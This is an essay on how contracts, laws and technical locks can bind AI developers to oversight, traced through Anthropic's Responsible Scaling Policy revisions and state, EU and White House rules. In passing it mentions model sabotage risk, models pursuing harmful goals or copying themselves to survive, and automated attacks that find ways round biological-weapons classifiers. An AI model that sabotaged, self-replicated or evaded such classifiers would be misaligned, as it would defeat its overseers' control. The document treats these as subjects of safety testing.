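# Technical enforcement and contractual commitment as ways to bind AI developers to oversight

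## What it takes to bind an AI developer

Oversight of an AI developer means that someone outside the company's management can find out what the company is doing and influence it. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to share information about risks with governments, let outsiders test their models, and publish and follow safety rules. Whether such a promise is binding depends on what happens when a company no longer wants to keep it.

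An AI developer can be bound by legal or technical means. The weakest legal instrument, and barely a legal one, is a pledge, which is a public statement that a company makes to nobody in particular and can take back. A company makes a contractual commitment to an identified party, and a court can enforce it. The broader term "legal obligation" covers any duty backed by a legal sanction, whether it comes from a contract, a licence or a statute. Technical enforcement uses hardware, software or cryptography to stop a forbidden act, or make it impossible to hide, without waiting for a court. For example, a chip could block training jobs above a set size.

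### Why a promise of oversight is hard to believe

A developer that promises oversight may later have strong commercial reasons to break its promise. Suppose it promises outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release. Six months later a rival releases something better, and waiting eight weeks would now lose the developer customers and worry its investors. Even if the managers were sincere, their incentives have changed, and anyone who heard the promise could have predicted that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without outside enforcement. When one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes.

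Outsiders also cannot see what happens inside an AI developer. Training happens on computers the developer controls, and its staff decide which test results to release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* examined the voluntary commitments that leading labs made to the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit. The labs had designed the commitments, defined the risks and picked the criteria for success, and the only check was their own reporting.

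*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on their commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score for information sharing was 53%. All sixteen got credit for having a forum or mechanism for sharing information, but only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, got credit for sharing information with government. Some of the others may have done so privately, but outsiders can't tell whether they did, which is why the study recommends public verification mechanisms for any future round of commitments.

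### Commitment, code and incomplete contracts

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied how people gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Nobody will believe him if he merely announces that he will go no higher. If he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the announcement becomes true, and the seller must accept his offer or lose the sale. But Schelling noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. He thought most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to other people, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less inclined to give way. A lock can be a stronger commitment. In a footnote, Schelling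 mentions trucks with a sign telling would-be robbers that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, which makes threatening the driver pointless.

The essay discusses promises separately, and they are closer to the developer's case. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, because nobody will lend to, or contract with, a party that cannot be sued. A party cannot make a binding promise if it has no assets to pay damages, if it has no audience before which it could lose its reputation, or if nobody can observe whether it performed. For the last problem, Schelling suggests basing the bargain on something observable, even if it is not what anyone wants. For example, a firm pays its salesmen on sales because it cannot measure effort. AI rules based on the computing power used in training work the same way. Schelling's point about release also applies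 to AI. If a developer signs an oversight agreement with a testing organisation or a ministry, the two signatories can release each other from it, and the public that was supposed to benefit has no say because it is not a party to the agreement.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig popularized the idea that a machine can do the work of a rule. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) argues that the internet's software and hardware regulate what people can do there. *Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) illustrates the idea with car radios. To reduce thefts, a state can raise the penalty to life in prison, or manufacturers can lock each radio electronically to one car, so that a stolen radio is useless. Either might stop the thieves, but the burdens they impose are very different. Law and social norms penalize people after they act, whereas a locked door stops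 a thief when he tries the handle, without police or a judge, even if he never knew about the lock. Lessig calls this self-execution. He accepts that locks can be broken and says that they constrain, "just not absolutely". The earlier essay also insists that people write the code and choose what it does, a point that enthusiasts for technical solutions tend to skip.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture in economics, starts from something lawyers had always known, which is that real contracts are badly worded and leave out important things. Hart and his co-author Sanford Grossman called the right to decide what the contract leaves out the residual control right, and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset. Their illustration is a power plant built beside a coal mine, with a long-term contract for quantity, quality and price. Ten years later, ash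 content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine may be within its rights to supply dirty coal, and it can charge heavily to switch to cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative supplier. The plant's best protection is to buy the mine in advance, but a mine manager who then needs permission for every improvement has less reason to think of any.

An AI developer is like the mine. It owns or controls the models, the computers and the records, so it decides any matter that the drafters of an oversight agreement did not foresee. If the agreement gives testers access to "each model before public release", and the company uses a powerful model internally for a year without releasing it, the testers have no claim to access that model. They are in one respect worse off than Hart's power plant, because his theory assumes that both parties can see what the contract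 left out, and testers may not know that the internal model exists.

People who write programs also fail to anticipate some situations, and the program runs anyway. James Grimmelmann's reply to Lessig, *Regulation by Software* (2005), places software at the far rule-bound end of the scale from precise rules to open standards. Software has no ambiguity or discretion, so there is nobody to ask what the parties would have wanted. This makes self-executing contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal without a court, both attractive and problematic.

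### Prevention, verification and sanction

The phrase "technical enforcement" covers three different functions. Prevention stops an act from happening, verification shows whether it happened, and a sanction penalises it afterwards. The lock on a bank vault prevents theft, while the camera above it only shows whether a theft happened and won't deter thieves if nobody will prosecute them.

A large share of the devices proposed for AI oversight produce evidence but do not stop a developer from doing anything. A chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, a practice called attestation. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. A tamper-evident seal reveals interference but, unlike a tamper-proof one, does not prevent it. A person must then act on the evidence by cancelling a licence, withholding a payment or going to court. *Scaling,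 Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of how AI vendors respond to rules, also concludes on economic grounds that accountability needs "both verifiability and power to act on what is verified".

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that preventing violations often adds little to verifying compliance. The paper concerns flexHEG, a proposal to equip AI chips with secure components that can both prove how the chips have been used and enforce rules about their future use. It argues that an actor willing to break a rule openly would simply move the work to chips without the component, while verification would already catch violations on chips that have it. This argument weakens as unmodified chips become scarce. Verification also can't undo the copying of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and the paper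 itself identifies keeping weights from being copied to unapproved devices as one use for which prevention would be worth having.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) considered how inspectors might check that a developer is following its safety case, a structured argument that a system poses acceptably little risk. Most of the techniques were immature, so anyone needing verification quickly would have to send inspectors to read the code. The paper adds that a developer can follow a bad safety case to the letter, so even perfect verification would not show that the safety case is sound.

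### A simple model of deterrence

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the standard model of deterrence, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The expected utility of the offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction and f is the monetary equivalent of the punishment. If the offender cares only about the average amount of money, this simplifies to Y − pf.

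Apply that to a developer. Let a breach of its oversight obligations be worth b. With probability p someone detects the breach and the developer pays a penalty S. Law alone binds if

b ≤ pS.

Now take away the law and put up a technical barrier. Attacking it costs c whether or not the attack works, and the barrier fails with probability q. The barrier alone binds if

qb ≤ c.

With both in place, the developer pays c for a chance q at a prize that the expected penalty has already reduced. If the penalty falls only on successful breaches, the two together bind when

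q(b − pS) ≤ c.

An invented example shows why this matters. Let b = 100, p = 0.2, S = 300, q = 0.1 and c = 5, with dollar amounts in millions.

| Arrangement | Average gain from a breach | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40 | No |
| Barrier alone | 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 | No |
| Both | 0.1 × (100 − 60) − 5 = −1 | Yes |

Together, the law and the technical barrier bind the developer, although neither is strong enough to do so alone. The law alone would need a penalty of 500 or a detection rate of one in three. The barrier alone would need to be twice as expensive to attack or half as likely to fail. Either improvement may be unachievable, because a penalty beyond what the company owns adds no deterrence and nobody knows how to build an unbreakable chip.

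The margin is thin, though. A breach pays again if its value, b, rises above 110, if detection drops below one in six, or if the barrier's failure rate climbs above one in eight. A close race between developers would push b up. The failure rate can also jump suddenly, because, as Grimmelmann points out, a program can go from working to broken "with the flip of a single bit". Once someone publishes a reliable way round the barrier, q jumps to nearly 1, c falls to nearly nothing, and only the law is left to deter the developer, which would still gain 40 million from a breach.

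A device that only verifies compliance affects p, the probability of detecting a breach. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.9 brings the expected penalty to 270, far more than the breach is worth. But if the penalty S is zero, even certain detection creates no expected penalty. Lessig's example of a radio that plays in only one car lowers b, the gain from a breach, because a thief can still take the radio but has less to gain from it.

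A tamper-evident barrier also lets the law punish attempts to break it. In the example, an attack on the barrier alone is worth 5 million on average. If one attempt in five is detected, a fine of 25 million for trying would cancel that gain, even with no penalty for the breach itself. This fine is a twelfth of S, and a court might well find it easier to impose.

In the simple model, deterrence depends only on the detection rate p multiplied by the penalty S, so a one-fifth chance of a penalty of 300 deters as much as a three-fifths chance of a penalty of 100. Becker mentions a common view among judges that certainty of detection deters better than severity of punishment, though he found no prominent theory that explained it. The developer can also influence p. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, the vendor controls much of what an ordinary auditor can see, and customers who cannot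 easily leave the vendor monitor it less. Penalties that depend on evidence then deter less. The paper's remedies include audit rights that do not depend on the vendor and mandatory incident reporting.

### What the model leaves out

The formulas count only breaches, but a barrier also blocks legitimate work, as when a chip misclassifies a weather simulation as a forbidden training run. A developer bears that burden every day, whether or not it ever meant to cheat. People can often agree to ignore a foolish legal rule, since it takes effect only when somebody invokes it. Grimmelmann observes that with software, they can at best try to undo what it has done. An override, an authorised way to suspend the rule, reduces the damage but gives an attacker another way to get past the barrier.

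The model also leaves out the difficulty of changing a rule. AI moves so fast that a limit that made sense when engineers designed a chip may be wrong by the time the chip is in a data centre. A contract can be amended with only two signatures, which helps when a rule is out of date but also makes it easier for a developer to escape a rule it no longer wants. It is hard to see how to get the benefit without the risk, since rigidity is what makes a commitment believable, as with the lock on Schelling's truck.

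Finally, in the model, every detected breach is penalized. In practice, a regulator may lack the will or the budget to act, and a government may depend on the company it ought to punish. If the enforcer acts on only four detected breaches in five, the expected penalty falls from 60 to 48, the developer's average gain rises from −1 to 0.2, and the combination no longer binds. Schelling observed that, in general, once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in not carrying it out. Self-execution is meant to solve this problem, but Lessig gives an example of its drawback. The original design for launching American nuclear missiles relied on crews in the silos, and tests found the crews unreliable. Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would be more dependable, but it would also remove the last people in a position to refuse.

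### Four questions

Four questions bring out most of what separates a binding arrangement from a decorative one.

How well a rule binds a developer depends partly on who can change it. A company can rewrite its own pledge, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause development. Public rules don't always last longer. A 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the US government, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the requirement ended with a change of administration. If a device enforces the rule, whoever can update its software or holds its keys can change the rule.

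If a developer attempts a forbidden act, the attempt may fail. If it succeeds and leaves evidence, what follows depends on who receives the evidence, what they can do with it, and whether they would want to.

Contracts can fail because they have gaps, because the parties renegotiate them, or because those responsible for enforcing them are reluctant to do so. Technical measures can fail through bugs or circumvention (getting around the measure without permission). They can also work exactly as built but produce the wrong result in a case their designers didn't anticipate.

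Enforcing a contract depends on a court with jurisdiction and a defendant with money, while a lock on a chip depends on the manufacturer, the secrecy of some cryptographic keys, and the developer having no other chips to use.

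## Published safety policies: Anthropic's pause commitment and the laws that followed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first public document in which a developer listed the safeguards it would put in place before training or releasing more dangerous models and promised to wait if they were not ready. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. By then Anthropic had withdrawn the promise to wait, while California, New York and the European Union were turning such policies into legal obligations.

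### The promise to pause

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of capability, Anthropic would need a stated set of safeguards before going further. The idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit tester of AI models now called METR. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2 applied to the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

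Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for safety policies, describes the company's "commitment to pause the scaling" of models as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Version 2.0 of the policy, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opens by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

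Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the procedure behind the promise most clearly. Anthropic would fully assess a model once its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated refinement. Unless the tests showed that the model was well short of a dangerous threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it, apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need ASL-4.

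Two of the thresholds concerned AI that does AI research. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would require ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would require at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model's weights.

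The pledge seems to have worked while the safeguards were within the company's means. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic credits the policy with making staff treat these protections as a condition of launch. But the company could also change the standard it had to meet, which few people who owe a duty can do. According to Anthropic's version history, version 2.2 of the policy, issued that same month, amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been.

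### An exception in a footnote

The promise had an exception from the start. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help prevent it. Version 2 widened the exception. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

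From October 2024, Anthropic had promised to pause unless it concluded that another developer would not. An imminent global catastrophe is rare, but it is normal for a competitor to have similar models and weaker safeguards in an industry whose leaders are a few months apart. Anthropic would also have judged for itself whether the competitor's safeguards were equivalent, relying on little more than what the competitor published.

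### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the escalating safety levels for future models and the general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

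Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required protection against theft by states for models that dramatically accelerate research. Version 3.0 only recommends this protection, which it calls Security Level 4, on a five-step scale devised by RAND, a research institute. The written case for acceptable risk also changed from a requirement to a recommendation. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of catastrophic risks without explaining why.

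Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a unilateral commitment. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures.

The main additions are two kinds of publication. One is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must give an overall assessment of the danger and the company's reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the same risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect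 some of its directors.

The other new publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways round its biological-weapons classifiers, and compared the results with those of the outside hackers it pays to look for such flaws. The goal was concrete, with a measurable result, and more informative than the old undefined ASL-4. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the comparison, an arrangement of the kind Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

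Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The bar for a highly capable model was that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just under the capability bar therefore needs no outside review. People inside Anthropic's governance decide whether a report meets both conditions.

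Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safety measures fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether either situation applies. Better ways to verify what rival developers are doing would therefore strengthen the promise, even if its wording stayed the same.

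Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and not all of the changes favoured the company. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still in force in November 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider has a vote, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

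### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if one stops while the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

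The problem is real, but it doesn't fully explain the change. The footnote in version 2 already covered competitors who raced ahead, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point from demanding safeguards, which it needed a reason to lower, to modest ones, which it raises if others do or if it has a clear lead. The argument also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the front. Any developer can believe that about itself, and a commitment doesn't restrain a company much if it lapses whenever the company believes this.

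Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came around to it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and that keeping the promise while using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They preferred that Anthropic retreat from the promise honestly. They also pointed out that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

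Another of the company's reasons was that the old policy discouraged candour, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Events in February 2026 support this. On the 10th, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold. A suspicious reader will say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was about to cross it. In the company's defence, it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, which partly overlaps with the case the old policy would have required.

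Anthropic also found its own rules too rigid. A review of the first year found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which seems reasonable, since rushing tests to meet a deadline makes them worse. Anthropic's larger example is less convincing. To show that a single company could not meet the higher safety levels, it cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". But the minimum in version 2.2 for the most advanced research models corresponded to Level 4, and Anthropic had said only that more might be needed.

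### A threshold reached

The new policy faced a serious test within nine months. By version 3.4, Anthropic had redefined the automated-research threshold so that either of two conditions would meet it. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes, or expects, AI progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9 (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

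On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus in a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the illustrative baseline above, that gives a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

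No test of AI progress can reliably tell 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous has some merit. But the complaint does not apply to the consequences of crossing a threshold, which Anthropic also weakened. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model that dramatically accelerated research without security against states. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review, none of which requires the company to delay training or deployment.

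Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. This counts against the most cynical view of version 3.0, because Anthropic accepted a costly delay for the same purposes the old promise had served. However, the company chose the length of the delay and could end it at any time.

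The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. He suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for legislation binding every developer. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumed that six generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the loss of human control, and calculated that the pledge would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. He admits that six is a guess, but whatever the number, Anthropic's voluntary wait is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei suggested for all developers.

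Amodei (2026) keeps a small part of the original promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but adds in brackets that "we would stop" if the company came to believe otherwise.

### Who could have enforced the old text?

For many critics, the worst part of version 3.0 was the breach of faith. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Anthropic's staff had encouraged such reliance. One of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published a 2023 essay titled *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the new policy, agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

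Anthropic answers that it always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to change it. Both sides can cite the text, since version 2 made the promise in its first sentence and the exception in a footnote. It isn't surprising that readers remembered the promise, given where it appeared.

Critics had almost no legal recourse. Anthropic wrote in its response to the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", so no other party could hold it to a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it is hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly changes its policy before departing from it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, such as when an employee turns down another job because of it. But a judge would probably ask how reasonable it was to rely on a document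 that Anthropic said it would keep revising. The only remaining check was the board, which approved the change.

In the deterrence model from the previous section, the chance of detection was 100%, because Anthropic announced the change itself. The penalty was whatever damage the company's reputation suffered, and the company evidently judged that it could bear this.

Investors can sue over material misstatements in a share prospectus, so what Anthropic tells them there about its thresholds has legal consequences that the policy itself never had. Zinner's comparison shows that the wording became franker from one filing to the next. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. Liability may not explain the change, since evidence was also accumulating. But securities law only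 protects investors from being misled, so a company that accurately discloses a dangerous plan has complied with it.

### Would a lock have done better?

If Anthropic had fitted its computers in 2023 with a technical lock that blocked training runs until the required safeguards were in place, it could not have dropped the promise by a board vote. But the original policy depended on a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help make a weapon, and no chip can measure those. A lock can count computing operations, so it could have enforced the rule about when to test by blocking training beyond a fourfold increase in computing power until someone with a cryptographic key certified that the tests had been done. It would still have missed increases in effective compute that came from better methods.

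Locking the thresholds would have preserved at least one mistake. Version 1 of the policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Thirteen months later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level first specified, did not justify ASL-3, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. Anthropic has since rewritten the automated-research threshold several times. If engineers had built the 2023 version into hardware, Anthropic would have been asking for an override by late 2024.

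This suggests a more modest design that locks the procedure but leaves the threshold adjustable. Someone outside management could hold the key, since a key held by the chief executive would add little to a pledge. The keyholder would release it once the tests were complete and an independent reviewer had read the results. Anthropic could still argue that a threshold was out of date, but it would have to persuade another person before the run started. The Trust would be a candidate to hold the key, though version 3.4 gives it no such power.

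### Three laws that give the policies force

A legislature can provide the enforcement that voluntary commitments lack, without building any technology. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after negotiations by Governor Kathy Hochul, closely follows California's law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to meet them.

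| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator receiving reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
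| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish a framework, follow it or report a serious incident; misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Chiefly failing to file required reports, or making false statements | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risk or report serious incidents; refusing the Commission information or access |
| May the developer rewrite its policy? | Yes, if it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must inform the AI Office, and its duties under the Act stay the same |
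| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its published safety policy for as long as the policy is unchanged. Anthropic would risk a penalty if it quietly ignored a safeguard in its published framework, but it could remove the safeguard and publish its reasons. It did roughly that with version 3.0, eight weeks after the law took effect. The law is useful because it prevents developers from secretly abandoning safeguards, but it would not have kept the pause commitment in place.

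Anthropic maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties and states in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it will deal with legal requirements elsewhere, so the scaling policy may not be the document that California enforces. A company can keep its more ambitious promises in a document it regards as voluntary and put only what it is sure of achieving into the one that carries penalties. The ban on misleading statements limits this slightly because it covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

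SB 53 gives companies an incentive to write vague rules, because it penalizes them for breaking their own rules and sets few minimum safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. The accusation was not an enforcement action, which only the attorney general can bring. But it shows that disputes under such a law will start with what the company meant by its own wording, and a company that makes less specific commitments will face fewer of them.

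The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was stronger. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what their own policies said. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor removed the prohibition and sharply reduced the penalties.

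The European rules come closest to the original promise to pause. Companies that sign the code agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, as Anthropic did, but they must report their framework to the AI Office. The Act's underlying duties bind both the companies that signed, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and those that refused, such as Meta. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither American law gives to anyone. This power applies only after release, so it cannot prevent a dangerous training run.

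The size of the fines also matters. A company that puts as high a price on a six-week delay as Amodei does would lose little by paying a single $1 million California penalty to avoid one. Penalties for repeated violations might add up, though, and a lawsuit by the state would do further harm to the company. In Europe, a company with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million, and the maximum rises with turnover. A fine that large could change a decision about when to release a model, provided the Commission is willing to impose it on an American company during a trade dispute.

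Congress could also override the American laws. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law where the two conflict or where Congress chooses to regulate the whole field itself. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. At the end of November 2026, Lotz described pre-emption as still under debate in Washington, with states still leading on regulation. The White House Accord, signed in September, is a set of voluntary commitments and displaces no state law.

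Anthropic's position on this has been unclear. In October, a federal bill it had drafted leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have pre-empted so much state law. A month later, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead set a weak standard and barred states from exceeding it, American developers' safety frameworks could go back to being pledges, and the European Commission would be the only one of the three enforcers left.

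## Outside auditors by agreement: the White House Accord, METR at Anthropic and OpenAI's pilots

A published safety policy leaves most of the reporting to the developer, even when a statute backs it. In the autumn of 2026, several American developers agreed to more intrusive oversight, in which outside evaluators would examine nonpublic models and records and publish their conclusions. A White House accord created a general expectation of such reviews, while private agreements between developers and evaluators set the terms.

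### The White House Accord

President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company, and Anthropic also signed. The accord contains four commitments. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, singles out the most important one for oversight, a promise to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

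The commitments in the White House Accord are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". A company that ignored them would not break any law, and no agency could fine it.

The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, on 3 December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they should audit against are settled.

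The dates make the pledge easier to check. In January it should be fairly clear whether Meta has an auditor, and the White House can embarrass the company if it doesn't. The existence of an auditor is the sort of observable stand-in Schelling recommended. But the private agreement determines what the auditor may see and say, so a company can hire an excellent auditor, give it a narrow question and a few documents, and still meet the deadline.

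### Two pledges of employee-like access

Earlier in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a stronger arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every leading developer would give evaluators working inside the company "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this step unilaterally and immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal in order to attack it.

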